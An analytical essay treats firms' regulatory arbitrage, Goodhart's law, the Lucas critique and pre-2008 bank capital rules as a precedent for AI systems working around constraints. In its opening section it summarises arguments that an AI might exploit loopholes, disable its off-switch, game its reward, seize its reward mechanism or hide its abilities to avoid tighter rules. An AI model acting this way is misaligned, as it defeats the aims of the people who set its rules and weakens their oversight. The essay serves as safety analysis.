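# Regulatory arbitrage by firms as a precedent for AI systems under constraints

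## The argument from firms to AI systems

Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that it is regulated less strictly while its economic substance stays much the same. A bank might move loans into a separate company that is required to hold less capital, or a carmaker might add weight to a model because heavier cars face an easier fuel limit. Firms can do this legally because they obey the rule as written, even though the conduct it was meant to limit continues in another form.

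Writers on AI safety cite regulatory arbitrage by firms when they argue that rules alone will not contain a capable AI system. They reason that firms pursue profit within constraints and keep finding ways around them, so an AI system that pursues a goal within constraints, and searches for loopholes faster than any legal department, will probably do the same. The strength of the comparison depends on what firms actually did and on the conditions that made it profitable.

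### Aim, rule and measure

Suppose a town wants children to reach school unhurt, so it sets a speed limit of 20 miles an hour on School Road and puts a camera halfway along. The aim is what the rule maker wants, here the children's safety. The rule is the binding text, here the 20 mph limit. The measure is the quantity the rule checks, which in practice is a car's speed as it passes the camera. One driver brakes for the camera, then speeds up above the limit. Another turns off before the camera and drives down the lane behind the playground at 40, the legal limit there. The camera records no violation by either driver and the children are no safer, but only the first driver has broken the rule.

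Lawyers draw the same line between evasion, which breaks the law and hides it, and avoidance, which lowers a burden within the letter of the law. Regulatory arbitrage is a form of avoidance. In the abstract of his article *Regulatory Arbitrage*, posted on TaxProf Blog (2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer describes parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment by restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics." Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, compares this with ordinary financial arbitrage, where a trader profits because the same thing sells at two prices. In regulatory arbitrage, the law creates the two prices.

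Fleischer's qualification about the underlying economics matters because a firm that shuts a dirty factory in response to a pollution tax has also changed its activity to lower its burden, but in that case the tax has succeeded. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes such cases by the law's purpose. A move to a new activity is sometimes deterrence, but if the new activity offends against that purpose as much as the old one did, the law has failed. Classifying a case therefore requires a view of the law's aim, and people dispute aims. Bittker (1973), in *Income Tax "Loopholes" and Political Rhetoric*, questioned the assumption that anyone can quickly and reliably tell a loophole from a fair provision. Tax law is full of clauses that one taxpayer resents and another regards as overdue relief.

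Some scholars of law and society call this conduct creative compliance. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) applies the term to people who meet the letter of a law while undermining the policy behind it. One of her examples is national insurance, which British employers and employees pay on salaries. Financial firms began to pay part of the salary as bonuses in shares, which were exempt and could be turned into cash at once. Lawmakers extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The firms then switched to fine wine, which has a clear price and sells readily but is not traded on such an exchange.

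The line between avoidance and evasion is less firm than their definitions suggest. Cornut St-Pierre, in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, notes that some writers equate tax avoidance with ordinary planning, while others group it with fraud because the goal and the effect are the same. According to McBarnet, the line is blurred in practice because a scheme's legality is only a claim until a court rules on it. Many schemes survive because no one contests them, and a scheme can lose in court without anyone branding it fraud.

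### A plant under an emissions limit

In economic terms, the firm in these stories is a constrained optimizer, meaning that it seeks the action that best serves its objective among those its constraints allow. A small numerical example shows what happens when what a rule measures differs from what the rule is meant to achieve.

A plant emits 100 units of a pollutant, and a new rule caps measured emissions at 60. The plant can cut its actual emissions by *a* units at a cost of *a*². It can also tune its operation to the test, which lowers the reading by *t* units without reducing emissions, at a cost of *t*²/3. To comply, it needs *a* + *t* = 40. Suppose its managers care only about cost and the rule doesn't forbid tuning.

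The limit is a binding constraint, meaning that it stops the agent from doing what it would otherwise choose. Without it, the plant would spend nothing and emit 100. (A limit of 120 would not bind, so the plant would have no reason to tune for it.) Compliance is cheapest when the last unit of abatement, which costs 2*a*, costs the same as the last unit of tuning, which costs 2*t*/3. So *t* must be three times *a*. Since the reading must fall by 40, *a* = 10 and *t* = 30. The plant spends 10² + 30²/3 = 400, compared with 40² = 1,600 if it complied through abatement alone. The reading is 60, which meets the limit, but the plant emits 90.

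The shadow price of a constraint is what the agent would gain from loosening it by one unit, and so what it would pay to get around it. For the tuning plant it is 20, since at a limit of 61 the bill would fall by almost exactly that much. For the honest plant it is 80. The honest plant is tempted to tune because it would pay up to about 80 to take one more unit off the reading, and the first unit of tuning costs only 1/3.

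If tuning becomes nine times as expensive, at 3*t*², perhaps because the regulator has designed a better test, the same calculation gives *a* = 30 and *t* = 10, and true emissions fall to 70.

| | Real abatement | Tuning | Reading | True emissions | Cost | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Tuning costs 3*t*² | 30 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 1,200 | 60 |
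| Tuning costs *t*²/3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 400 | 20 |

The reading is 60 in every row, so an inspector who sees only readings cannot tell the three plants apart. A stricter limit does not always solve the problem. Where tuning is cheap, lowering the limit by one unit cuts true emissions by only a quarter of a unit, and even a limit of zero would leave them at 75. Where tuning is expensive, the same change cuts true emissions by three quarters of a unit, and a limit of about 47 brings them down to the 60 that the regulator wanted. The outcome depends on the relative cost of the two methods, which can change. If engineers at the plant in the middle row discover the cheaper method of tuning, true emissions rise from 70 to 90 with no change in the rule or the reading.

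The example also illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. Before the rule, no plant had a reason to pay for tuning, so years of data would have shown a perfect match between the reading and the smoke. The limit ended the match by making high readings expensive. (The Lucas critique, which concerns the use of past behavior to predict the effect of a new policy, rests on the same kind of response.) *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI, arguing that a small ambiguity in a safety instruction can matter more as a system uses more computing power to plan.

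### The claim about AI systems

An early and blunt version of the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2011. In the thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, one participant said that an AI built to maximize utility, a single score for how good an outcome is, would treat any rule that lowers the score as an obstacle to overcome. The participant asserted this more than argued for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out the mechanism in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

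Suppose a system ranks actions by some criterion, and its designers penalize the top-ranked action, *X*. Whatever made *X* score well is still in the criterion, so the new winner may well be *X*′, the action most like *X* that escapes the penalty. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers attach a penalty of 100 points to that. It turns to cocaine, then to research on a drug that isn't on any list. The programmers ban the forcible use of any psychoactive drug, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do the injecting, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise voluntary use. After each patch, the behavior looks fine until a gain in capability gives the AI new options. British employers moved from shares to wine in much the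 same way, though they needed no gain in capability to do so.

Yudkowsky does not claim that this will happen to every system under every rule. He gives three preconditions:

- The system chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which the reason for picking *X* also favors things like *X*.
- The domain is rich, meaning that nobody can be sure of having described all of *X*'s neighbors. In tic-tac-toe a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square is a substitute. The chemistry of euphoria allows no such check.
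- The system has no exact test for what its designers value. Chess is a rich domain too, but a chess program can identify a won position exactly, so its programmers face no endless run of patches.

He then turns to people, though he cautions that humans who obey the law "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms." But some economic actors expect no legal or social penalty for following the letter of a law while violating its spirit. When a profitable strategy becomes illegal, these actors very often switch to a similar one that falls just outside the law's wording. Arbital offers this as a sign that the theoretical argument works in practice on at least some agents. This is a modest claim, because it concerns only people who don't expect such penalties and implies nothing about how common they are.

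In the comments below the entry, a critic named Paul accepts most of the reasoning but doubts its importance. He considers designs of the form "maximize this, minus a penalty for that" so hopeless that he expects sensible developers to build something else, and he reads the argument as a proof that one approach is absurd. Yudkowsky answers that advanced systems will end up maximizing something over a rich space, whatever their designers call them. The behavior of firms cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people will build.

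The comparison with tax law comes from Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) considers a robot that might disable its own off-switch so that nothing can stop it from fetching the coffee. The logician Moshe Vardi proposed adding a prohibition to the goal, so that the robot must fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could leave the switch intact and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. He compares writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have failed to do for thousands of years, and derives what he calls the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine stands to gain from some outcome, he argues, it is "generally going to be impossible for mere humans to write prohibitions" that prevent it from achieving that outcome or an equivalent one.

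This claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's, and stronger than the tax comparison can support, because tax laws with loopholes still raise a great deal of revenue. The LessWrong essay *Can we rely on law* more cautiously argues that eliminating loopholes is probably impossible, but that legal systems have managed them with leaky, slow methods. Russell's argument therefore has to assume that a "sufficiently intelligent" system would make those methods useless. His remedy is to change the objective, since he thinks the best way to stop tax avoidance is to deal with someone who wants to pay tax. He also argues that people leave most loopholes alone either because they understand the moral principle behind the law or because they lack the ingenuity to find the gap.

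Bengio and colleagues draw the most explicit parallel between companies and AI systems. They compare a corporation's profit to an AI system's reward, with fines or closure making lawbreaking costly. Society intends the corporation to maximize profit while following the law, but the corporation may instead look for loopholes, for example by using a large team of lawyers to work on legal tax avoidance, or break the law where no one can detect it. Bengio and colleagues equate the search for loopholes with reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. They describe this behavior as already common in AI. A company may also lobby to change the law itself, which corresponds to an AI system seizing control of the mechanism that issues its reward.

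The passage groups together two kinds of conduct that the example of the drivers on School Road distinguishes. A tax shelter exploits the gap between a rule and its aim, while undetected lawbreaking exploits the gap between the rule and what is measured. An AI developer can address the first kind by writing a clearer rule, but this does not address the second.

### Five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out as a chain of steps, but between them they rely on five premises.

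1. **The constraint leaves the objective untouched.** The firm still wants profit after the rule arrives, and the AI still ranks actions as it did before, apart from the ones the rule covers. Russell's willing taxpayer is a case where this premise is false. McBarnet doubts that it holds for everyone under a law: in her account creative compliance takes a particular attitude, which regards the law as material to work on and not as a legitimate policy to carry out.

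2. **The constraint binds.** A rule against something no one wanted to do will have a spotless record, and that record is no evidence that the rule would hold under pressure. Bengio and colleagues think it highly likely that a safety goal would conflict with an AI system's main goal, which amounts to saying that the safety goal would bind.

3. **The measure differs from the aim.** In the example it was the difference between a reading and the smoke. For AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that the difference is unavoidable in general, because a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviors. For a single pollutant it may only take a better meter.

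4. **The space of actions is rich.** Some permitted action must come close to the forbidden one in what it achieves. The law on company accounts shows how little room is enough. Under Britain's Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. McBarnet describes a way past both tests. A held half the shares and its bank the other half, each appointed half the directors, and A's directors had two votes apiece. A thus controlled B, and B's debts stayed out of A's published group accounts. A new act in 1989 asked instead who actually exercised dominance, which is much harder to design around than a percentage.

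5. **Search is cheap relative to the gain.** The permitted neighbor may exist and still cost too much to find or to use.

If all five conditions hold, the agent will find and take an action that satisfies the measure but defeats its aim. If one fails, a simple rule may work well. Firms have both succeeded and failed at arbitrage, and the failures are therefore as informative as the successes.

The AI texts give the fifth premise the least attention and assume that the system's intelligence satisfies it. For firms it matters a good deal. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), why there is not more arbitrage, given how much companies gain from it. She starts from limits Fleischer identified: the law itself, the cost of making deals, professional and ethical restraint, and politics. A lawyer's refusal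 to sign an opinion discourages a scheme, as does the prospect of an angry legislature. Schneier, in *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020), an essay that treats loopholes as a kind of software vulnerability, argues that machine-learning systems will naturally find them because the rules of the system are their only constraints. He still described using such a system on the tax code as science fiction, though "not stupid science fiction." *Can we rely on law* predicts that AI will speed up the discovery and spread of loopholes and make widely available what once required expensive legal advice.

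In the plant example, tuning saves 1,200. If the managers must first spend 1,500 on consultants to learn how to tune, they will abate honestly, the reading will be 60, and the regulator will conclude that the rule works. If the same advice costs 100, they will buy it and tune instead, and the reading will still be 60.

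## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

The best-known case of a statistical relation failing once policy relied on it comes from macroeconomics, though nobody involved was looking for a loophole. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published nearly a century of British figures in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, applied the relation to American prices and treated the curve as a menu of choices between unemployment and inflation. They suggested that a country that wanted unemployment no higher than 3 percent might have to accept prices rising by as much as 4 to 5 percent a year. They did not claim that this trade-off would last forever, though many later writers have said they did.

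For a while, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment seemed to hold. According to Petroff, in the online textbook *Macroeconomics, Chapter 14*, the US government brought unemployment down from 5 percent to 3.8 percent between 1964 and 1968 in exchange for about 3 percentage points of extra inflation. A chart in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) shows a clear downward curve for the 1960s, but the companion chart for 1970 to 2015 shows no such pattern. By 1971 the terms of the trade-off were already a worry. Okun (1971), in *The Mirage of Steady Inflation*, cited an estimate that holding inflation to 2 percent would require unemployment of 5½ percent.

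Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown, and the Fraser Institute's book describes them as essentially alone in doing so. They argued that inflation lowers unemployment only when people don't expect it. Employers see the prices of their goods rising and hire more workers, who accept wages that will buy less than they think. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for higher wages and the extra jobs disappear.

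A simple equation shows how the error arises:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that for many years people expect inflation of 2 percent. Actual inflation wobbles around that figure, and an economist who plots the data finds

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The curve fits the data perfectly. The economist tells the government that 6 percent inflation will lower unemployment to 3 percent, and in the first year it does.

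| Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 |

Once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the country has higher inflation with no lasting drop in unemployment. Getting unemployment back to 3 percent then takes 10 percent inflation, and 14 percent once people expect 10. Returning to 2 percent inflation while people still expect 6 raises unemployment to 7 percent. The economist's arithmetic was correct, and another fifty years of the same data would have given the same answer.

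Humphrey (1986), in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, distinguishes three views of the curve: a lasting trade-off that governments can exploit, a temporary one that disappears as expectations adjust, and a correlation that governments cannot exploit even temporarily. The equation above reflects the second view. Humphrey traces a similar conclusion back to John Stuart Mill in 1833, long before Friedman and Phelps revived the idea.

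### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas turned this episode into a general argument about using past behavior to predict the effect of a new policy. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, began from the way economists then modeled an economy:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is what the government does, *ε* is random noise and *θ* is a set of numbers describing how people behave, which economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they inserted a new path for *x* and kept *θ* as it was. Lucas objected that people choose their behavior in light of what they expect the government to do. He therefore wrote the government's policy as a rule with parameters of its own, *λ*, and let behavior depend on them:

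*x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, *λ*, *η*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*(*λ*), *ε*ₜ)

where *η* is noise in the policy itself. A change in *λ* thus has two effects. It changes what the government does, and it changes *θ*, the way everyone else responds. The old models captured only the direct effect.

In the example, *λ* is average inflation under the policy, and one element of *θ* is the intercept of the economist's line. The intercept is 5 + 0.5*λ*, so it is 6 when average inflation is 2 percent and 8 when average inflation is 6 percent. An intercept estimated under one policy does not hold under the other.

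The slope can shift too. In Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve, a producer sees the price of its product rise and can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. The more of the rise it attributes to its own market, the more it increases output. When the two sources of price movement are equally variable, it attributes half of a surprise to its own market. That share falls to a quarter if erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level. A government that makes heavy use of surprise inflation to raise output therefore weakens its effect.

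Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. He assumed that equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year and that capital costs the firm 14 percent a year. If we ignore the tax on profits, holding a machine priced at 100 for a year costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit of 10 percent lowers the price of a new machine to 90 and the value of a year-old one to 76.5, so holding it for a year costs 26.1, a saving of 2.9.

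Now suppose firms know that the credit is on one year and off the next. In a year with the credit, a firm pays 90 for a machine that will be worth 85 a year later, when new machines are no longer discounted. The year costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6. In a year without the credit, the firm pays 100 for a machine that will be worth 76.5, and the year costs 37.5. The difference is 19.9, almost seven times the saving from the permanent credit, so firms will crowd their purchases into the cheap years. Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5 for a credit that lasts one year after an average of five years without one. The studies he criticized assumed that firms would regard every tax change as permanent.

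Lucas did not deny that the old models forecast well. Forecasters kept refitting them, so the estimates followed slow changes in behavior, and new policies rarely affected a forecast for the next quarter. But he thought this success was no evidence of what would happen under a policy no one had tried. His objection was that the true *θ* changes when the policy does, and better estimates of the old value cannot correct for that.

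### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

People often conflate the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. Goodhart's law doesn't explain the breakdown it describes. Campbell's law, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is about social indicators, such as a school's exam results, and attributes the breakdown to corruption. It holds that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

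Lucas's explanation for why the Phillips curve breaks down does not require anyone to corrupt the data. Workers who expect 6 percent inflation ask for higher pay, while the unemployment figures stay accurate.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four types. The regressional type comes from noise. Selecting the top scorers on an imperfect test, for example, also selects people who were lucky that day. In the extremal type, a relation that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it, as when a wind gauge reads low in a gale stronger than it was built for. In the causal type, the regulator's action breaks the relation it relied on. A wind model may show where to put a windmill, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model inaccurate. Only the adversarial type requires another agent with its own goals.

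The plant that tunes its operation to the emissions test is an adversarial case. It also fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story, perhaps a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Once the regulator attaches a penalty to the reading, the plant changes the reading through its tuning, a cause that was absent from all the earlier data. The remedy depends on the type of failure. A more accurate gauge reduces the harm from noise, and data from more extreme conditions help with gales, but neither reveals a cause that nobody has yet had a reason to change.

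### A limit on the measure

Like the economist, the plant's regulator relied on past data. Smoke and readings had moved one for one, but once she capped the reading at 60, each further one-unit drop in the reading reduced smoke by only a quarter of a unit.

In Lucas's terms, *λ* describes the limit and how she tests for it, and *θ* is the line that connects the reading to the smoke. Before the limit, that line is

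emissions = reading

and afterward it is

emissions = 75 + 0.25 × reading

The regulator can re-estimate it after a few years of trying different limits. But suppose she then improves the test, so that tuning costs nine times as much. The line becomes

emissions = 25 + 0.75 × reading

and her new estimate is out of date as well. It was correct only for plants facing the old test.

### Agents who foresee the next rule

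Workers in the Phillips example only had to notice inflation after it arrived. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered people who predict what the government will do. Suppose a society would prefer to have no houses on a flood plain. If people knew that the government would never build dams to protect such houses, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the dams will be worth their cost. So they build on the plain, and the army's engineers later build the dams and levees.

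Kydland and Prescott call the government's policy consistent, meaning that each decision is the best available given what has already happened and given that later decisions will be made the same way. The result is still worse than the government could have achieved by committing to a policy in advance.

The same thing happens to the government in the Phillips example if it dislikes both inflation and unemployment. Say it wants to minimize

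(unemployment − 3)² + 0.25 × inflation²

If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 2 percent inflation, which gives 4 percent unemployment. Suppose people always expect last year's inflation rate. Next year they expect 2 percent, so the government chooses 3 percent and unemployment is 4.5 percent. The year after, it chooses 3.5 percent and unemployment is 4.75 percent. Inflation eventually settles at 4 percent and unemployment at 5 percent. People who foresee this will expect 4 percent inflation from the start. A law that held inflation at zero would have left unemployment at the same 5 percent. Kydland and Prescott reach the same conclusion with an equation of the same form.

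A plant's expectations about the regulator can make it more or less likely to cut its emissions. If it expects her to ban tuning next year, it may install scrubbers now, since it will need them anyway and installing them early saves the cost of tuning in the meantime. But if it expects her to relent when enough other plants miss the limit, it may install nothing, like the people building on the flood plain.

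The regulator may also tighten the limit whenever a plant beats it. Suppose a quiet season would let an honest plant report 59 at no cost. If she then sets next year's limit at 59, the plant's cost of real abatement rises from 40² to 41², an increase of 81, so its managers will prefer to keep the reading at 60. An agent that expects the rule to tighten when it performs well has a strong reason to hide how much it could do, whereas one that considers only the present rule has none.

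### Risk models that change the risk

Banks use statistical models to estimate how much they might lose, and regulators have based rules on those estimates. A common measure is value at risk, which at the 99 percent level is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, offered a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

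Daníelsson's reasoning follows Kydland and Prescott, who had described economic planning as a game against rational people, whereas engineering is a game against nature. A forecast of financial risk, unlike a weather forecast, affects what it predicts, because traders respond to it and their trades determine the risk. When banks follow different strategies, their trades roughly cancel out. But if they all use similar models under similar limits, a shock pushes them over those limits together, and they sell the same assets at once. The selling drives prices down further and makes buyers harder to find. He believes this happened in 1998. Banks had fitted their models to several calm years, and then Russia's financial crisis raised the volatility of some assets from 16 to 40.

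The 1987 stock market crash, his other example, shows that the corollary is too strong as worded. Many investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them all to sell futures as prices fell. Regulation played no direct part, as Daníelsson acknowledges. In both episodes, many institutions acted alike. A rule can make that worse by imposing one model on everyone, but institutions can also converge on a model without any rule.

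Some models also forecast badly for reasons unrelated to feedback. Daníelsson calculated the ratio of how often losses exceeded the forecast to how often they should have, so the ideal ratio was 1. For one standard model, it ranged from 0.37 to 2.18 across different assets and settings. He separately warned that traders can deliberately lower a value-at-risk figure, because it depends on a single point in the range of possible losses. By contrast, the rush to sell in 1998 did not require anyone to cheat.

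Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager quoted by VoxEU, accepted that models fitted to the past have faults but said he still needed something practical and objective to set and enforce limits. A regulator has the same need, and she can know that a measure will degrade without knowing what to use instead.

### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists ran into the problem when they began training programs that make decisions about people. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, treats it as a game. The decision maker first publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects applicants based on their recorded features. Each applicant then changes those features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. In the resulting Stackelberg equilibrium, the decision maker has chosen the classifier that will be most accurate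 after applicants respond to it as well as they can.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose honest credit score is at least 60. A loan is worth 20 to an applicant, and padding the score costs 2 a point, so anyone will pad by up to 10 points. A cutoff of 60 therefore admits everyone with an honest score of 50 or more. A cutoff of 70 admits only the people the bank wants, though those with honest scores below 70 must pay for padding to get a loan they deserve. The bank can choose this cutoff only because it knows what padding costs. If the price falls to 1 a point and the bank doesn't notice, a cutoff of 70 admits everyone from 50 up.

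*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, assumes less about the people involved. It requires only that the data depend on the model in use, whatever the reason people respond to it. The data come from a distribution *D*(*θ*), where *θ* now stands for the model's parameters. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it performs best when every possible model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model when the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, but a stable model need not be optimal.

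Each year, the government in the Phillips example chose the best point on the current curve. It settled at a stable 4 percent inflation, although the optimum was zero. Kydland and Prescott had noticed the same pattern when policymakers re-estimate their models after every change of policy. In most of their examples, the process converged on a consistent but inferior policy. In some, it did not converge and made the economy less stable.

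### How large the effect is

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for his argument that people's behavior shifts when policy does. They also tested whether the relation describing British money demand held steady while the processes driving it changed, and they report that the critique failed. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how many Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s had similarly rejected the critique as a general principle and asked whether it mattered in practice.

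In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tried to explain why the effect was so hard to see. Estimates suggested that the US Federal Reserve had changed how it responded to inflation, yet simple models fitted to past data had often stayed fairly stable. He simulated an economy in which people look ahead, so that the critique holds by construction, and changed the policy rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. A backward-looking model fitted to the simulated data showed little sign of the change. He reasoned that either the policy shifts are too small to matter much or the link from policy to behavior is too weak.

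Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that the usual tests for stability tend to miss real shifts in behavior because they assume that a model's random errors are equally large before and after a policy change. In their simulations, a tougher policy on inflation also made the errors smaller. When they corrected for this, they found the shifts in both simulated and actual US data.

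Both sides of this dispute accept that behavior can depend on policy, but they disagree about how much. The dispute also concerns fairly modest changes in how a central bank sets interest rates, which few households follow closely. A first limit on a quantity that nobody had any reason to manipulate is a much bigger change, and the firms it binds have a lot of money at stake. The stability of monetary models is therefore weak evidence that a regulator's data will remain reliable after she imposes her first rule.

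A deeper objection concerns the models that Lucas's followers built to replace the old ones. These relied on "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes and the available technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) observed that economists had put relatively little effort into testing the critique's empirical importance, and asked whether anyone could find specifications that don't vary with policy. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion (2012) complained that macroeconomists decide which parts of a model count as structural by consensus, not evidence. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* starts from work arguing that even the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy is open to the critique's own logic.

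The plant's cost of tuning may likewise change in response to the limit, even though it looks like a deep parameter set by technology. Before the limit, engineers had no reason to study how to tune. The limit creates demand for a cheaper method, so a cost that had been stable for decades may start to fall.

### What the rule maker has to model

The critique implies that a rule maker should model the agent's goals, its options, what it would give up by choosing each one, and what it expects her to do next. A longer series of readings would not have helped the plant's regulator. If she had known the costs of abatement and tuning, she could have predicted emissions of 90 before the limit took effect and spent her budget on a better test first.

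Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence," by which he meant announcing rules and sticking to them. This is sound advice for a central bank, whose task becomes easier when people expect low inflation. It is riskier for a pollution inspector. If a plant's operators know exactly when and how she will measure its smoke, their behavior is easier to predict, but partly because they will tune the plant for that measurement.

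Her forecast is also limited by her list of what the plant can do, because the reading will not reveal any method she left out.

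## Bank capital before 2008: moving loans off the balance sheet

The first international rules on bank capital also depended on a list. Regulators sorted bank assets into a few classes and set a capital requirement for each. This gave banks a reason to look for arrangements that carried low requirements.

A bank's capital is mainly the money its owners have put in or left in the business, which the bank never has to repay. A bank with $100 million of loans might have funded them with $92 million borrowed from depositors and other lenders and $8 million of capital from shareholders. If the loans lose $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors get all their money back, but a $10 million loss exceeds the bank's capital and leaves it unable to repay everyone it owes.

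Shareholders often want a bank to hold less capital than regulators require. A profit of $1 million is a return of 12.5 percent on $8 million of equity, but nearly 25 percent on $4 million. A failing bank also damages other banks and the businesses that borrow from them, and its shareholders don't pay for that damage. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) give this unpaid damage as the economic reason for a minimum, and add that the prospect of a government rescue makes it more tempting to borrow too much.

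### One weight for every company

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988) recorded an agreement among the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, to apply common minimum capital standards by the end of 1992. The accord dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* records that in 1989 four US agencies finalized the rules that applied the accord to American banks.

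The accord multiplied each asset by a risk weight and required capital of 8 percent of the total:

required capital = 8% × (weight₁ × asset₁ + weight₂ × asset₂ + …)

Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of zero, most home mortgages 50 percent and ordinary company loans 100 percent. So a bank had to hold $4 million of capital against $100 million of mortgages and $8 million against $100 million of company loans. The requirement for company loans was the same whether the borrower had almost no debt or was close to bankruptcy.

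Suppose a severe recession would cost a bank 2 percent of its safe company loans and 10 percent of its risky ones. If the bank had $50 million of each, it would lose $6 million, which its $8 million of capital would cover. If it then sold the safe loans and lent the proceeds to risky companies, its capital ratio would still be 8 percent, but the same recession would cost it $10 million and make it insolvent.

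The flat weight gives the bank a reason to make this trade. If a dollar of equity costs 5 cents a year more than a borrowed dollar, the requirement adds 0.4 percentage points to the cost of every company loan. A very safe company won't pay that, because it can borrow more cheaply by selling bonds. A risky company has fewer alternatives, and its interest rate leaves more room for the extra cost.

In 1999 a Basel Committee working group (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues) reviewed the evidence on whether banks had moved into riskier assets with the same risk weight or used other forms of capital arbitrage. Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2015) quote the group's conclusion in *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* that banks had learned to exploit the broad risk categories, and that for some banks the capital requirements had probably begun to lose their meaning.

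### How a conduit works

Regulators had lowered capital requirements for banks that sold loans in packages, a practice known as securitization, because they expected the buyers to take on the risk of losses. Asset-backed commercial paper conduits let banks get the lower requirement while keeping nearly all the risk. A conduit worked in five steps.

1. A bank, the sponsor, sets up a separate company whose only purpose is to hold financial assets.
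2. The company, called a conduit, buys loans or securities that typically run for three to five years. Some come from the sponsor, others from its customers or other lenders.
3. The conduit pays for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU, usually for 30 days or less. The main buyers are money market funds, which want something very safe.
4. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper and uses the proceeds to repay the old.
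5. The sponsor promises that if the conduit can't sell new paper, the sponsor will provide the money to repay the old paper in full.

The last step makes the paper safe enough for a money market fund to buy. It also exposes the sponsor to much the same losses as if it had kept the loans.

Regulators distinguished credit guarantees from liquidity guarantees. A sponsor that gave a credit guarantee had to pay even if the loans defaulted, so it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the loans were not in default. Regulators regarded this as help with a temporary shortage of buyers, and the 1988 accord required no capital for lending commitments of a year or less.

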